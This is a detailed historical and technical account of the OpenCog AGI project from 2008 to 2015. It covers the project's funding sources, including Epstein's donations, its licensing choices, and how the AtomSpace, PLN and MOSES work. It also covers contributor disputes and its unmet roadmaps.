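# OpenCog as an open-source AGI project, 2008–2015

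## How did OpenCog begin, and who paid for it?

OpenCog is an open-source project for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can learn and reason across many domains at or above the human level. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur, started it in 2008 with code from his company, Novamente LLC. The seed money came from Novamente and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute dropped the project within about two years. After that, the largest known sums came from the Hong Kong government.

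People used the name OpenCog for two things. The OpenCog Framework is a general software platform, which *The Open Cognition Project*, a page on the project's wiki, likens to an operating system. It includes a store for knowledge in the computer's memory (the AtomSpace), a scheduler that gives each program its turn to run (the CogServer), and an interface for plugging in learning and reasoning programs. OpenCog Prime, which Goertzel later renamed CogPrime, is his design for an AGI to be built on that platform. A researcher who thought his design hopeless could still use the framework for another one. While the Singularity Institute was still paying some of the programmers, Goertzel wrote in a forum comment that human-level AGI was reasonably likely within three to ten years. That forecast was about Prime, not the framework, and it assumed adequate funding.

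### Novamente and the Singularity Institute

Before Novamente, Goertzel ran another AI company, Webmind, which briefly had plenty of money. By his account, Novamente never did. The first OpenCog code came from Novamente's proprietary AI system, the Novamente Cognition Engine.

The Singularity Institute had started with a different aim. From 2000 to 2006 it gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it changed the wording in 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder and researcher at the institute, introduced the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, pointed out that nobody had specified exactly what this means. Goertzel took it to mean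 AI that promotes joy and growth, both individual and collective, and respects people's freedom to choose.

The institute was small and depended on a few rich supporters. Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000) gave most of what it raised from the public in 2007, according to *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax returns. Goertzel joined with the title of Director of Research to run an AGI programme alongside Yudkowsky's, and the two did not work closely together. In 2008 the institute and Novamente jointly seed-funded OpenCog, as Goertzel (2010) recalled in a blog post. OpenCog was the only research he directed at the institute.

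### How the code came out

Opening OpenCog's code to the public took most of 2008. Some reference works date the release to 21 January 2008, but that is probably the date of an early entry in the code's revision history, made before outsiders could see the code.

In January the institute began paying Gustavo Gama, a full-time systems engineer, and Joel Pitt, a part-time AI developer. Its executive director, Tyler Emerson, announced the project at the end of February in an email to supporters, *February 2008 Update* (Emerson, 2008). He described the planned framework and named Goertzel as its leader, with David Hart, the institute's Director of Open Source Projects, helping to manage it. Gama and Pitt were to produce the first release, but Emerson gave no date for it. He asked volunteers to sign up to a mailing list in the meantime. He added that the early software would fall far short of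 AGI, so the deeper ethical issues would arise in practice only later. By March the developers were aiming to release the framework in the second half of the year and were releasing parts of the software as they went.

The main body of code was still in a private repository at Vetta Labs, a software company. On 18 May Hart (2008), in *preparing to move opencog to public VCS* (version control system, which keeps the successive versions of a program), proposed moving it by Friday 23 May to Launchpad, a public site that hosts open-source projects. The deadline came from Google Summer of Code, a yearly programme in which Google pays newcomers to write code for open-source projects. Its students were due to start coding on 26 May, and Google paid for eleven of them to work on OpenCog and a sister project that summer, according to Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008).

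Gama (2008) replied that he had copied the main line of code to Launchpad, and he told his colleagues to work there from then on. Before the move, he had added copyright notices, authors' names and the licence to the files by hand. He warned that he had probably missed some authors because there were so many files.

The documentation lagged behind the code. In his message of 18 May, Hart was still asking Goertzel when the first round would be ready. The OpenCog Prime wikibook, an online book setting out Goertzel's design, appeared with a roadmap on 6 August, ten weeks after the students started work (Hart 2008, *OpenCog Prime Wikibook and Roadmap*). Developers were still porting parts of the Novamente engine in 2009, so the public repository of May 2008 held only a portion of what Novamente had built.

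### The licence

The developers changed their minds about OpenCog's licence. Hart and Goertzel first planned to release version 1.0 of the framework under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), and they presented this plan at the AGI-08 conference in Memphis in March 2008. The GPL lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who passes on a changed copy must supply the source code on the same terms. Because this rule applies only to copies that are passed on, a company could have improved OpenCog in private and sold access to it as an online service without having to release the source code for its improvements.

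By April the developers were leaning towards a stricter licence, the GNU Affero GPL, whose version 3 was less than five months old. It adds a term to the ordinary GPL so that people who use the software over a network can obtain its source (Free Software Foundation, 2007). Under this licence, the company with the online service would have had to offer its modified code to its customers. This mattered for an AI engine that might run on a server and control characters in a virtual world.

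Without an exception, the licence would also have covered plug-ins. On the usual reading of the GPL family, a plug-in linked to a program forms one work with it, and anyone who distributes the two together must license the whole on the program's terms. Hart (2008) therefore suggested on the developers' mailing list a linking exception borrowed from GNU Classpath, a free set of Java libraries. Developers could then link MindAgents, OpenCog's plug-in algorithms, to the core while keeping them under another licence such as Apache 2.0. It is a little unclear which licences Hart meant to allow. The Classpath wording allows plug-ins under any licence, including closed ones, but Hart also spoke of revising the exception later to admit new open-source licences, which suggests that he had something narrower in mind.

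Hart's message also described a licensing arrangement. Contributors would keep the copyright in their code and grant a second copyright to the Singularity Institute, which could then offer the core on other terms, including proprietary licences for Novamente and other companies. This would have suited Novamente, which was free to keep using its own old code but would otherwise have needed permission to build closed products on code added by volunteers and the institute's programmers.

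In May, Hart told the list that all the work should be released under version 3 of the Affero GPL with the Classpath exception, though the exact text still had to be settled before release. The institute would hold the copyright in the code it had paid for, and Novamente would hold the rest. His sample notice for Novamente's files was dated 2002 to 2007, which suggests that some of the inherited code went back to 2002.

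### Why the Singularity Institute withdrew

On the wiki, the developers credited the institute mainly with funding and Novamente mainly with staff and other resources. No source found so far gives the amount the institute spent. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the institute's public tax return for 2008, but ProPublica's entry in its database of nonprofit filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, has no extracted figures for any year before 2010. The outsider's review of the returns gives no sum for OpenCog either. The institute paid for one full-time engineer, one part-time developer and some work by a third programmer, so the amount was probably modest.

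The support ended some time before October 2010. In his blog post that month, Goertzel wrote that the relationship had "diminished substantially" when Emerson passed leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar. The institute then decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus. Goertzel eventually gave up the title of Director of Research, since he was no longer directing research there, and stayed on as an adviser. He seems to have held no grudge, and he credited the institute with being instrumental in starting OpenCog.

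Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt instead emphasised that the institute, which had helped to found OpenCog, had recently preferred closed approaches to AGI development, in which a selected group works in private. They did not say that this preference had caused the withdrawal, and it may have strengthened only afterwards. Still, the two accounts are compatible. In 2010 Goertzel described the institute's researchers as avoiding practical AGI work altogether because they thought it too dangerous without a design that could be proved safe in advance. A new director of such an organisation had little reason to keep paying for public AGI code.

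Both accounts come from the side that lost the money, and no official statement of the institute's own reasons is known. GiveWell (2011), the charity evaluator's record of a February 2011 conversation with the institute's staff, does support the change of focus. The staff spoke of getting more people interested in their work and preparing for a future Friendly AI team. Their programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. Money may also have played a part. According to the *SIAI* review, 2008 was the only year up to 2009 in which the institute ran a deficit, and in 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803. However, neither Goertzel nor Pitt gives money as a reason.

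### Hong Kong and the matching funds

Commercial work was another possible source of income. Novamente had worked with the Electric Sheep Company on AI-controlled dogs for Second Life, an online virtual world. The dogs could learn new tricks, but the market for virtual worlds declined and the companies never launched them, according to an OpenCog announcement quoted in LittleSis' *M-Lab Hong Kong Polytechnic University and OpenCog Foundation have/had a generic relationship*. In October 2010 Goertzel (2010) complained in another blog post that he had the framework and the people to build a "virtual toddler" and lacked only proper funding. He had earlier estimated the need at $10 million a year for a decade, or $1.5 million a year if everything went well.

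He got much less, and it came from Hong Kong. The M-Lab at Hong Kong Polytechnic University won a grant from the government's Innovation and Technology Fund for a toolkit to create intelligent characters in video games, and the project formally began that October. The government paid 90 per cent and Novamente 10 per cent, according to OpenCog (2011), the team's interim report. Novamente's share was roughly US$40,000, which implies a total of about US$400,000. Most of the money was for salaries, and Pitt was the team leader.

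A second grant, for 2013 and 2014, funded software that would let toy robots learn, communicate and show individual personalities. According to Goertzel's description on LittleSis, it paid for six programmers to work on OpenCog. The split was again 90 to 10, and the robot maker Hanson contributed two humanoid robots. A later list of supporters quoted on LittleSis, apparently OpenCog's own, also includes the Proteus Foundation but gives no amount.

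Under the 90 to 10 rule, the government contributed nine dollars for every private dollar, so a fairly small donor could make a large difference. One such donor was Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who went to jail in Florida in 2008 on prostitution-related charges, one of them involving a minor. In its 2011 report for Epstein's foundation, the OpenCog team stated that the first $20,000 of Novamente's share had come from the foundation through Humanity+, a nonprofit that Goertzel chaired.

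In 2026, after the US Justice Department released its files on Epstein, Goertzel published *Goertzel vs Epstein*, which lists the payments he could reconstruct. Epstein gave $20,000 in 2013, $45,000 in 2014 and $35,000 in 2015 to meet the private-funding requirements of Hong Kong grants for OpenCog applications. Goertzel also remembers Epstein giving about $50,000 in 2009 to support six months' work on *Engineering General Intelligence*, the two-volume book that sets out the OpenCog Prime design.

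Mycroft reviewed nearly 800 pages of the files for the South China Morning Post article *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*. He found that Epstein gave at least US$113,000 to support OpenCog between 2010 and 2015, and that this money helped secure at least HK$8.9 million in government grants. He also wrote that no evidence connects Goertzel with Epstein's crimes. The Beachcomber's *Islander bankrolled by Epstein on and off for nearly two decades* (2026) converts the grants to about US$1.14 million, which is less than Goertzel's minimum for a single year.

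Goertzel's own figures are not entirely consistent. He says he received about $360,000 in total from Epstein, for OpenCog and everything else, and that about $100,000 of it came after Epstein's 2008 sentence. But his itemised list shows $100,000 in 2001, for a fellowship at the University of New Mexico, and about $260,000 from 2009 onwards. The list also shows only $10,000 passing through Humanity+ by the end of 2011, while the team's May 2011 report gives $20,000. Goertzel says some details may be slightly off because he reconstructed the list mostly from the released emails. He also says he regrets taking the money.

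## How did AtomSpace, PLN and MOSES work?

Goertzel's OpenCog Prime design combines a shared memory, the AtomSpace, with several learning and reasoning programs. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws conclusions from the uncertain statements stored there, and MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search) finds small programs that do a given job. Goertzel (2012) warned in *CogPrime*, an overview of the design, that OpenCog's code covered only part of it.

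### The AtomSpace

The AtomSpace is a network of nodes and links. A node can stand for a concept, a word, a number, an object or a procedure, and a link states a relation. "Cats are animals" takes two nodes and one link:

```
SubsetLink
    ConceptNode cat
    ConceptNode animal
```

The order matters, because the link makes cats a subset of animals and not the reverse. A link can also join more than two things or point to another link. In Goertzel's example, one link states that Ben Goertzel is incompetent, and another ties that statement to the concept of golf, so the system will not treat him as incompetent at everything. Because nodes and links behave so similarly, OpenCog's developers call both Atoms.

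A SubsetLink represents how much of one category falls within another, such as the share of cats that are animals. Other links, such as IntensionalInheritanceLink, represent shared properties. An IntensionalInheritanceLink can run from "whale" to "fish" because whales have so much in common with fish, although no whale is a fish. The English names are mostly for human readers. In a working system, most Atoms would have no English label, and their meaning would come from their links to other Atoms.

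Each Atom carries a truth value and an attention value. In its simplest form, the truth value consists of a strength, which is a probability, and a confidence, which reflects the amount of evidence. The cat link would have a strength close to 1, and its confidence would depend on how many cats the system had come across. The attention value consists of short-term importance, which governs the Atom's share of processor time, and long-term importance, which governs whether it stays in memory. A fact can be certain but unimportant to the current task, such as the fact that cats are animals when a robot is stacking blocks.

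Importance works as a kind of currency that Atoms pass to one another. When someone mentions a cat to the robot, the "cat" Atom gains short-term importance and passes some of it to its neighbours, especially along HebbianLinks, which record that two things tend to occur together. "Mouse" and "animal" gain importance too, but "bridge" does not. The Atoms with the highest short-term importance make up the attentional focus, and the reasoning and learning programs take most of their material from it. If PLN uses a link from "cat" to reach a conclusion that serves one of the robot's goals, that link gains more importance. If nothing uses the link, it drops out of the focus but can stay in memory if its long-term importance is high enough. When the system needs space, it forgets Atoms with low long-term importance, but tends to keep those from which it could work out the others again.

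Goertzel expected this spreading to create a second form of memory. The concept "cat" would consist of a few strong links, which he called the key, and a large web of weak associations, which he called the map. Activating the key would activate the map, and activating enough of the map would bring back the key. Even if the system lost the key, it could probably rebuild it from the map with some effort. He conjectured that this arrangement would be useful for AGI.

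A flexible store is also hard to search. OpenCog searched its store with the Pattern Matcher, which finds every part of the network that fits a template, such as everything that cats eat. In *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?*, Goertzel (2020) wrote that the tool was powerful but had become a problem, because it had no built-in way to check the types of Atoms and developers found it awkward to call outside software, such as neural networks, during a search. By then he was planning a replacement.

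### PLN

PLN calculates the truth value of a new statement from the truth values of old ones. For a statement that rests directly on observation, the strength is the share of favourable cases. The confidence comes from the number of cases, n:

c = n / (n + k)

Here k is a constant that sets how quickly confidence rises with more observations. Confidence approaches 1 but never reaches it. With k = 10, a robot that has seen 8 of 10 cats chase a ball gives "cats chase balls" a strength of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.5. After it has seen 72 of 90 cats do so, the strength is still 0.8 but the confidence is 0.9.

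The central rule is deduction, which goes from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C". Write s_AB for the probability that an A is a B, and s_B for the probability that anything at all is a B. The rule is:

s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

The first term covers the As that are Bs, and the second covers the rest. Suppose a vet treats 1,000 animals, of which 200 are cats (s_B = 0.2) and 300 live indoors (s_C = 0.3). Four in five of the cats live indoors (s_BC = 0.8). Students own some of the animals, and nine in ten of those are cats (s_AB = 0.9). What share of the students' animals live indoors?

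The cats contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rule also uses the share of non-cats that live indoors. There are 160 indoor cats, which leaves 140 indoor animals among the 800 non-cats, a share of 0.175. Non-cats make up a tenth of the students' animals, so they contribute 0.1 × 0.175 = 0.0175. Adding the two contributions gives 0.7375.

The calculation assumes that students' cats are as likely to live indoors as other cats, and that their other animals are as likely to live indoors as other non-cats. In probability terms, A and C are independent both within B and outside it. The five input numbers don't guarantee this, and PLN returns 0.7375 in each of the following cases even though the true answers differ. Suppose that students own 100 of the animals, 90 of them cats. The vet's books include 40 outdoor cats, and all 40 could belong to students. If the students' ten other animals also live outdoors,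 only 50 of the 100 live indoors, and the true answer is 0.5. If students keep all their animals indoors, it is 1. If they own only 40 animals, 36 of them cats, all 40 could live outdoors, which would make the answer 0.

The inputs also have to be consistent with one another. If the system estimated that only a tenth of all animals lived indoors (s_C = 0.1) but that 160 in 1,000 were indoor cats, the rule would give a negative number of indoor non-cats. A system that collects its probabilities piecemeal from experience can easily end up with inconsistent estimates like these, so it has to check them before applying the rule.

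Deduction can be combined with Bayes's rule, which reverses a link. If students own 100 of the 1,000 animals, the share of cats that belong to students is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.45. With both rules, PLN can also reason from effects to likely causes. In one such test that Goertzel proposed for a robot in a preschool, women feed the robot more often than men do, and it has to judge whether someone who has just fed it is a man or a woman.

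#### Indefinite probabilities

A strength and a confidence are a fairly limited summary of what a system knows. Goertzel agreed with the AI researcher Pei Wang and the statistician Peter Walley that single-number probabilities make it awkward to track amounts of evidence. He also thought the standard theories of imprecise probability had technical limits, so he and his colleagues developed their own version, called indefinite probabilities.

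An indefinite probability consists of an interval, a credibility level and a number of future observations. For example, it might give a 90 per cent chance that the system's estimate will lie between 0.7 and 0.9 after 20 more observations. To apply a rule, the software draws many possible values for each premise, runs the rule on each set, and summarises the spread of the results, so that the conclusion reflects the uncertainty of the premises.

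This does not repair the independence assumption, though. Suppose the share of cats among the students' animals could be anything from 0.8 to 1, and the other inputs stay fixed. The deduction rule then gives answers between 0.675 and 0.8. If students own all the outdoor cats, the true answer is 0.5, which is still outside that range.

#### How PLN differs from NARS

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) influenced PLN a good deal. Like PLN, NARS represents knowledge as links between terms and calculates confidence from the amount of evidence, using the same type of formula. But Wang rejects probability theory as a foundation because he thinks a system that never has enough knowledge or computing time cannot maintain one consistent set of probabilities for all its beliefs.

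For the vet's animals, NARS multiplies the values of the two premises and gets 0.72. Unlike PLN, it ignores how common cats and indoor animals are in general, so it adds nothing for the students' other animals. The gap between the two systems' answers widens when the first premise is weak. If only a tenth of the students' animals are cats, NARS gets 0.08 and PLN gets 0.2375. NARS also gives its answer very low confidence in that case, which means it treats the premises as almost no evidence on the question.

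PLN therefore infers more from the same premises, but it also needs an estimate of how common every concept is within a chosen population. The proportion of cats, for example, is very different at a vet's and in a forest. Goertzel chose probability because he found the theoretical arguments for it persuasive and because it had worked so well in other areas of AI and applied science. Those successes are a reason to take PLN seriously, but they came mostly from systems built for one task, where a designer can choose the population in advance.

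### MOSES

Some knowledge, such as a robot's procedure for building a tower, is easier to store as a program than as a set of statements. OpenCog wrote such procedures in Combo, a small language close to LISP, and used MOSES to find them. Looks introduced MOSES in his doctoral dissertation, *Competent Program Evolution* (2006).

Looks wanted to improve on genetic programming, which starts with a population of random programs, keeps the ones that score best on the task, and makes new ones by changing them and swapping pieces between them. Most swaps make the programs worse. Researchers already had a better way to search when a solution consisted of a fixed list of settings, which was to build a statistical model of which settings worked well together and use it to propose new solutions. Programs rarely come in that form, but people could work out a suitable list by hand for each problem. Looks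 wanted to automate that step.

Take the task of predicting which visitors to a preschool will not come back. MOSES goes through the following loop:

1. It chooses an exemplar, a program that has scored well so far. At the start this can be a trivial one. Suppose that it is now "wears a tie AND (wears a tie OR is male)".
2. It reduces the exemplar to a normal form. This one shortens to "wears a tie", which gives the same answer for every visitor. Without this step, programs that look very different may behave identically, and the search wastes time on them.
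3. It defines the variations to search. Each variation is a "knob" with a few settings. One knob might leave out "is older", add it, or add its opposite. Ten such knobs with three settings each give 59,049 programs, all of them fairly close to the exemplar.
4. It scores a sample of these programs and models which settings go together in the best ones. Perhaps "is older" helps only in programs that also include "is male". A search that tried one knob at a time could miss this. MOSES uses the model to generate further programs, and scores those too.
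5. It keeps the best results, with a preference for short programs, and picks a new exemplar from among everything it has kept.

The new exemplar has a new set of knobs, so the search can gradually move to programs it could not reach at the beginning. The "meta-optimizing" in the name refers to this outer loop.

The best-known benchmark in the thesis is the artificial ant, an old test problem for genetic programming. A program has to guide a simulated ant along a broken, winding trail and collect all the food within a limited number of moves. It can check for food directly ahead, turn the ant, and move it forward. Methods are usually compared by how many candidate programs they have to run before they can be expected to find a perfect one. In Looks's comparison, MOSES had to run about 23,000, roughly a twentieth of the 450,000 for ordinary genetic programming. Evolutionary programming, a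 related method, needed 136,000.

That large improvement is weak evidence for the particular design of MOSES. *Solving the artificial ant on the Santa Fe trail problem* (2007) describes a quite different method that needed 20,696 evaluations. It systematically goes through all small programs and uses them to build useful subroutines. So a result of this size evidently doesn't require modelling which variations work together. Counting evaluations also makes MOSES look somewhat more efficient than it is, since it leaves out the time spent simplifying programs and building models.

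Goertzel wrote in 2012 that MOSES was far more effective than genetic programming on relevant classes of problems, but that it still needed testing on complex and difficult ones. He listed commercial uses in finance, genetics and marketing, most of them unpublished. His team had concluded that normal forms were essential and that plain hill climbing was effective for fairly simple problems. Hill climbing makes small changes, keeps any that help, and starts again from a random point when it gets stuck.

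### Cognitive synergy and the blocks example

PLN and MOSES have the same basic weakness, which is that the number of possibilities they must search grows very quickly with the length of the inference chain or program. If ten combinations of rule and fact could support each statement, for example, PLN has a million possible six-step chains to choose from. Goertzel did not think either method could cope with this alone. He proposed cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that learning methods with a shared memory can help each other when one gets stuck.

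He returned to the preschool to show how this would work. A robot has to estimate whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN works backwards from the question, lists the rules and facts that might settle it, and uses past inferences to estimate which are likely to succeed. None looks promising, so the system gives MOSES lists of people who did and did not become regular visitors. MOSES finds that older males in ties tend not to come back. Bob is an older male in a tuxedo. PLN now has a rule to start from. It reasons that a tuxedo is a similar form of fancy dress and extends the rule to Bob, which MOSES could not have done by itself.

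In the full design, MOSES and PLN also divide the work of achieving goals. The system stores what it learns about acting as statements of the form "in this context, this procedure will achieve this goal", each with a truth value. Given the context and the goal, MOSES can search for the procedure. For example, a virtual dog can learn what pleases its owner after the word "fetch". PLN can search for the context, as when a dog that has got food by begging works out where begging will succeed again. PLN also estimates how likely the whole statement is to be true.

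Goertzel's most detailed example begins with a teacher asking an agent, in a virtual world or a robot body, to use blocks to build something the teacher has not seen before. After a few false starts, the agent builds a figure with four wheels and a chassis as well as a torso, arms and a head. The teacher calls it beautiful and asks what it is, and the agent answers that it is a "car man".

This scene uses nearly every part of the design. The request raises the short-term importance of the goal of pleasing the teacher, and that importance spreads to everything the system knows about building with blocks. PLN uses past experience to link possible actions to the goal, and the agent starts to experiment, perhaps in an internal simulation first. The agent has learned that new concepts often surprise people, so importance also spreads to a program that blends existing concepts. Most of the blends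 are useless, but one is "car man". MOSES or hill climbing then finds a procedure for making an arm out of blocks. PLN predicts how a structure will turn out before the agent builds it. For example, a tall, thin one may fall over, and a lopsided one will not look much like a person. When an attempt fails, its Atoms lose short-term importance but may keep enough long-term importance for the agent to recall them later. When the teacher praises the agent, importance spreads back to the Atoms and procedures that led to the car man, which makes the agent more likely to use them again.

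Goertzel offered this example as a thought experiment about how the system would work once completed. He acknowledged that a programmer could write a far simpler program for this one task, but argued that the same general mechanisms would handle many other tasks.

#### The argument and the evidence

The case for cognitive synergy rests mostly on plausibility. Goertzel pointed out that the brain combines many specialised, closely cooperating structures, and that no single algorithm had produced general intelligence. These observations make combining methods worth trying, but they give less reason to expect this particular combination to work. Evolution adapted the parts of the brain to one another over a very long time, and Goertzel himself called it a tall order to get the same cooperation from algorithms that separate research communities had developed for different purposes. Each time PLN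 calls on MOSES, the system may also have to score thousands of programs, so the call helps only if it saves more time than it takes. Goertzel recognised this and made it a condition that the methods help each other without unreasonable delays.

There was little measured evidence of synergies between the components. Goertzel wrote that his reasons for expecting them were "essentially qualitative". He and his colleagues had proved no theorems about them and had observed them only in simple cases. Looks's ant result is not evidence of synergy, because it concerns MOSES alone.

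Goertzel explained the lack of evidence by arguing that the system is hard to test in any meaningful way until nearly all of it is built and running together, and that tests of PLN or MOSES in isolation reveal little about the design as a whole. This may well be true, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, because a disappointing result from an incomplete system can always be blamed on the missing parts. Developers could have run a more modest test much earlier by giving a system the same set of problems with and without the calls between PLN and MOSES, and comparing how many it solved in a fixed time. The 2012 overview reports no such comparison.

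Six years later, Goertzel defined the idea mathematically in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2018). He specified what it means for a process to be stuck, and proposed that synergy exists when working through another process takes less effort than continuing alone. He still described cognitive synergy as a "possible" general principle of intelligence. He hoped the definition would be a step towards proving theorems about synergy and measuring how much of it a given design allows.

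## What did contributors build, and what did outsiders make of it?

### Google Summer of Code

The best-documented outside contributions to OpenCog came through Google Summer of Code. In 2008 the project received 70 proposals for its 11 places. Linas Vepstas, a core developer who worked mainly on language, remembered many of the proposals as mediocre and many as great (Vepstas 2009, *Google Summer of Code 2009*). Goertzel reviewed the results on the Google Open Source Blog in November 2008, but he was assessing his own project and described only four of the eleven students' work.

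Goertzel was most impressed by Filip Maric's parser. OpenCog used a program called RelEx to work out the grammatical relations in English sentences, and RelEx depended on an open-source program called the link parser. Maric replaced the link parser's core algorithm with one built on a Boolean satisfiability solver, which looks for values of true-or-false variables that meet a set of conditions. In a parser, a variable can represent whether two words are linked, and the conditions can represent the rules of grammar, so each solution is a possible reading of the sentence. Goertzel reported that the new parser found the best readings faster than the old one, but he gave no timings and thought it needed another couple of months' work.

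Cesar Maracondes worked with Joel Pitt on moving PLN from Novamente's proprietary code into OpenCog. Goertzel wrote that they had made a lot of progress. Ten days earlier, Gama had described the PLN work to other developers as "rather painful" and incomplete. The two remaining projects were for OpenBiomind, OpenCog's sister project for analysing biological data. Bhavesh Sanghvi built a graphical interface in Java for biologists who did not want to type commands. Paul Cao added a method to select the most informative measurements in a dataset. Goertzel wrote that the results on real data "seem good", but again gave no figures.

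In 2009 about 50 students applied for nine places, and Goertzel (2009) thought 20 to 25 of them deserved funding. Three of the nine he chose had already contributed code. Google paid each student $4,500, according to an OpenCog blog post reproduced on Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects. Joel Lehman extended MOSES to evolve neural networks, Ruiting Lian worked on generating English sentences, and David Kilgore worked on letting people program OpenCog in Python. Kilgore's project apparently did not produce a usable release quickly, because a developer was still promising a Python interface about two years later.

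Google rejected OpenCog's application to its Summer of Code programme in 2010. Goertzel started a petition and wrote to Leslie Hawthorn, who ran the programme. She replied that OpenCog had reached the last round and done nothing wrong, but that Google had some better applications (Goertzel 2010, *Chat with Leslie Hawthorn (GSoC administrator)*). Google rejected the project again in 2011. By 2015 OpenCog was back in the programme with 14 student projects, including two to connect it to Minecraft. The OpenCog Foundation, the nonprofit that by then represented the project, also reported a team in Hong Kong and a laboratory with ten developers in Addis Ababa.

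### How the developers worked together

The archive of opencog-dev, the first mailing list for developers, begins in March 2008 and contains 562 messages, but many were not discussion. About two-thirds of the first 162 were automatic reports on whether the latest code had compiled.

In October 2008 the developers argued at length on the list about where to put new code. They kept two copies of the program, "main" and "staging". Gama wanted everyone to add work to staging, and he would copy it to main once it was stable. Vepstas had been putting all his work into main for months. He had not heard of the policy, because the others had discussed it on a list whose messages were not reaching him. When Gama spoke of overwriting main, Vepstas feared losing several months' work. He also needed a stable version, since he was already using OpenCog in production. Pitt needed code that was split between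 the two copies.

Cassio Pennachin, another developer, justified the split by saying that code in staging only had to work as software, whereas code in main would also have to perform acceptably as AI. But Gama acknowledged that the tests of AI performance were "currently nonexistent". The developers therefore could not yet apply the split they were arguing over in the way Pennachin intended.

Trent Waddington, an outside programmer who had contributed some code, thought the real grievance was that nobody was working with Vepstas. He thought Vepstas was trying to make OpenCog do something interesting while the others added code and hoped it would be useful later. Pitt objected that this belittled their efforts. Goertzel denied that only Vepstas was doing serious work, and explained that most of the others were busy porting Novamente's code. A large part of PLN, for example, had to change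 before any of it would fit into OpenCog, so its developers could not add it gradually as Vepstas wanted.

The argument also exposed a problem for newcomers. When Pennachin wrote that anyone interested in the dispute was welcome on opencog-dev, Waddington pointed out that the list was closed. Hart explained that to join, people had to submit code and show that they could work with the team. Those who wanted to add code directly also had to sign an agreement with the Singularity Institute. Alejandro Dubrovsky replied that this would put off people like him, who might fix small things now and then if they could follow the discussion. Anyone could read the archive on the web, but he found that painful. Goertzel agreed with him, and the developers soon replaced opencog-dev with an open list on Google Groups (Hart, *Announce*). A separate list for users already existed, but nobody was using it,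 and Hart said it was meant for when OpenCog had actual users.

The developers put some effort into teaching people. Ari Heljakka recorded a video introduction to the PLN code in August 2008, and Goertzel gave weekly tutorials in an online chat room that winter. In May 2008, Hart suggested a one-day developers' workshop to coincide with the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI (Hart 2008, *possible CogDev Workshop '08 in October*). The workshop took place that October at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, and 30 people came. OpenCog credited the summit with raising attendance.

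### What ran by 2015

OpenCog's best-known demonstration was a virtual pet, which developers ported from Novamente's PetBrain in 2008 and 2009. Around 2011, people could run the pet in Multiverse, a platform for virtual worlds, but they needed both Linux and Windows. The demonstration showed that OpenCog could control a character but not how well the character learned, and no published measurements are known. It is also uncertain whether PetBrain was released commercially, since *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) still listed it as software "to be launched" in a children's game in April 2010.

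Developers also used OpenCog to control a Nao, a small humanoid robot, at the BLISS laboratory in China. In Hong Kong, the team with the government grant was building a toolkit for characters in Unity, a popular system for making video games. One developer expected it to be much easier to use than the existing programming interface, which he called "really tough to understand". The surviving descriptions of these projects do not include success rates or comparisons with simpler programs. A robot or game character can also look clever because someone wrote good rules for it by hand, so such demonstrations are weak evidence of general intelligence.

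The evidence for single components is a little better. Pitt tested PLN on word associations. If a text linked one word to a second and the second to a third, PLN estimated how strongly the first and third were related. OpenCog's blog described the test data as "very simple", and Pitt used PLN's simpler truth values rather than indefinite probabilities. A new method for working out which sense of a word a writer meant was "reasonably accurate (i.e. not terrible)", according to another post on the blog.

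MOSES was the most carefully measured component, though Looks had measured it in 2006, before OpenCog existed. It ran as a separate program, and companies could use it on their data without the AtomSpace or PLN. By 2015 the developers considered hill climbing combined with crossover the best search method for some of its standard test problems. Crossover, which swaps pieces between programs, was the method Looks had set out to improve on.

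### Roadmaps and forecasts

The developers had expected much more by then. *RoadmapDetail*, OpenCog's plan for 2009 to 2011, had two phases. By the end of the first, an agent in a virtual world would be able to hold a simple conversation about what it saw. In one example, a person hides a ball under a cup before another character, Bob, arrives. The agent knows where the ball is and that Bob did not see it being hidden. In the second phase, the agent would watch two people playing catch, build models of them out of blocks, and use the models to act out the game.

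The plan required the agent to do this kind of thing reliably. A few polished examples would not count, because OpenCog could have produced those with far less work. Goertzel and his colleagues believed that they already had all the ingredients and "just" had to extend, tune and combine them. But their task list included finishing PLN, and OpenCog could not yet produce any language. RelEx also struggled with short or ungrammatical remarks, which make up much of ordinary conversation. The second phase included designing and testing a connection between PLN and MOSES, on which the hypothesis of cognitive synergy depended.

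A later roadmap, covering 2011 to 2023, scheduled a virtual agent with "toddler-level" intelligence for 2011–2012 and a complete, integrated early version of an AGI for 2013–2014. An artificial scientist would be running a small biology laboratory by 2017–2018, and human-level AGI would follow in 2019–2021. The developers warned that the dates depended on funding and on their design being at least approximately right.

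The student projects of 2015 give a rough idea of how far behind schedule the work was:

| Planned work | Planned for | Student project in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Form new concepts by blending old ones | 2009–2011 | Implement a blending algorithm |
| Recognise objects with DeSTIN, a vision system | 2011–2012 | Improve DeSTIN's image classification |
| Build a general engine for reasoning rules | 2013–2014 | Move PLN's old rules to the new engine |
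| Connect OpenCog to a large, permanent knowledge store | 2013–2014 | Link the AtomSpace to a graph database |

Some of these projects improved on earlier work, so they do not prove that the developers missed every target. But the "car man" in Goertzel's blocks example depended on a blending algorithm, and a student was still due to implement one four years after the first roadmap ended.

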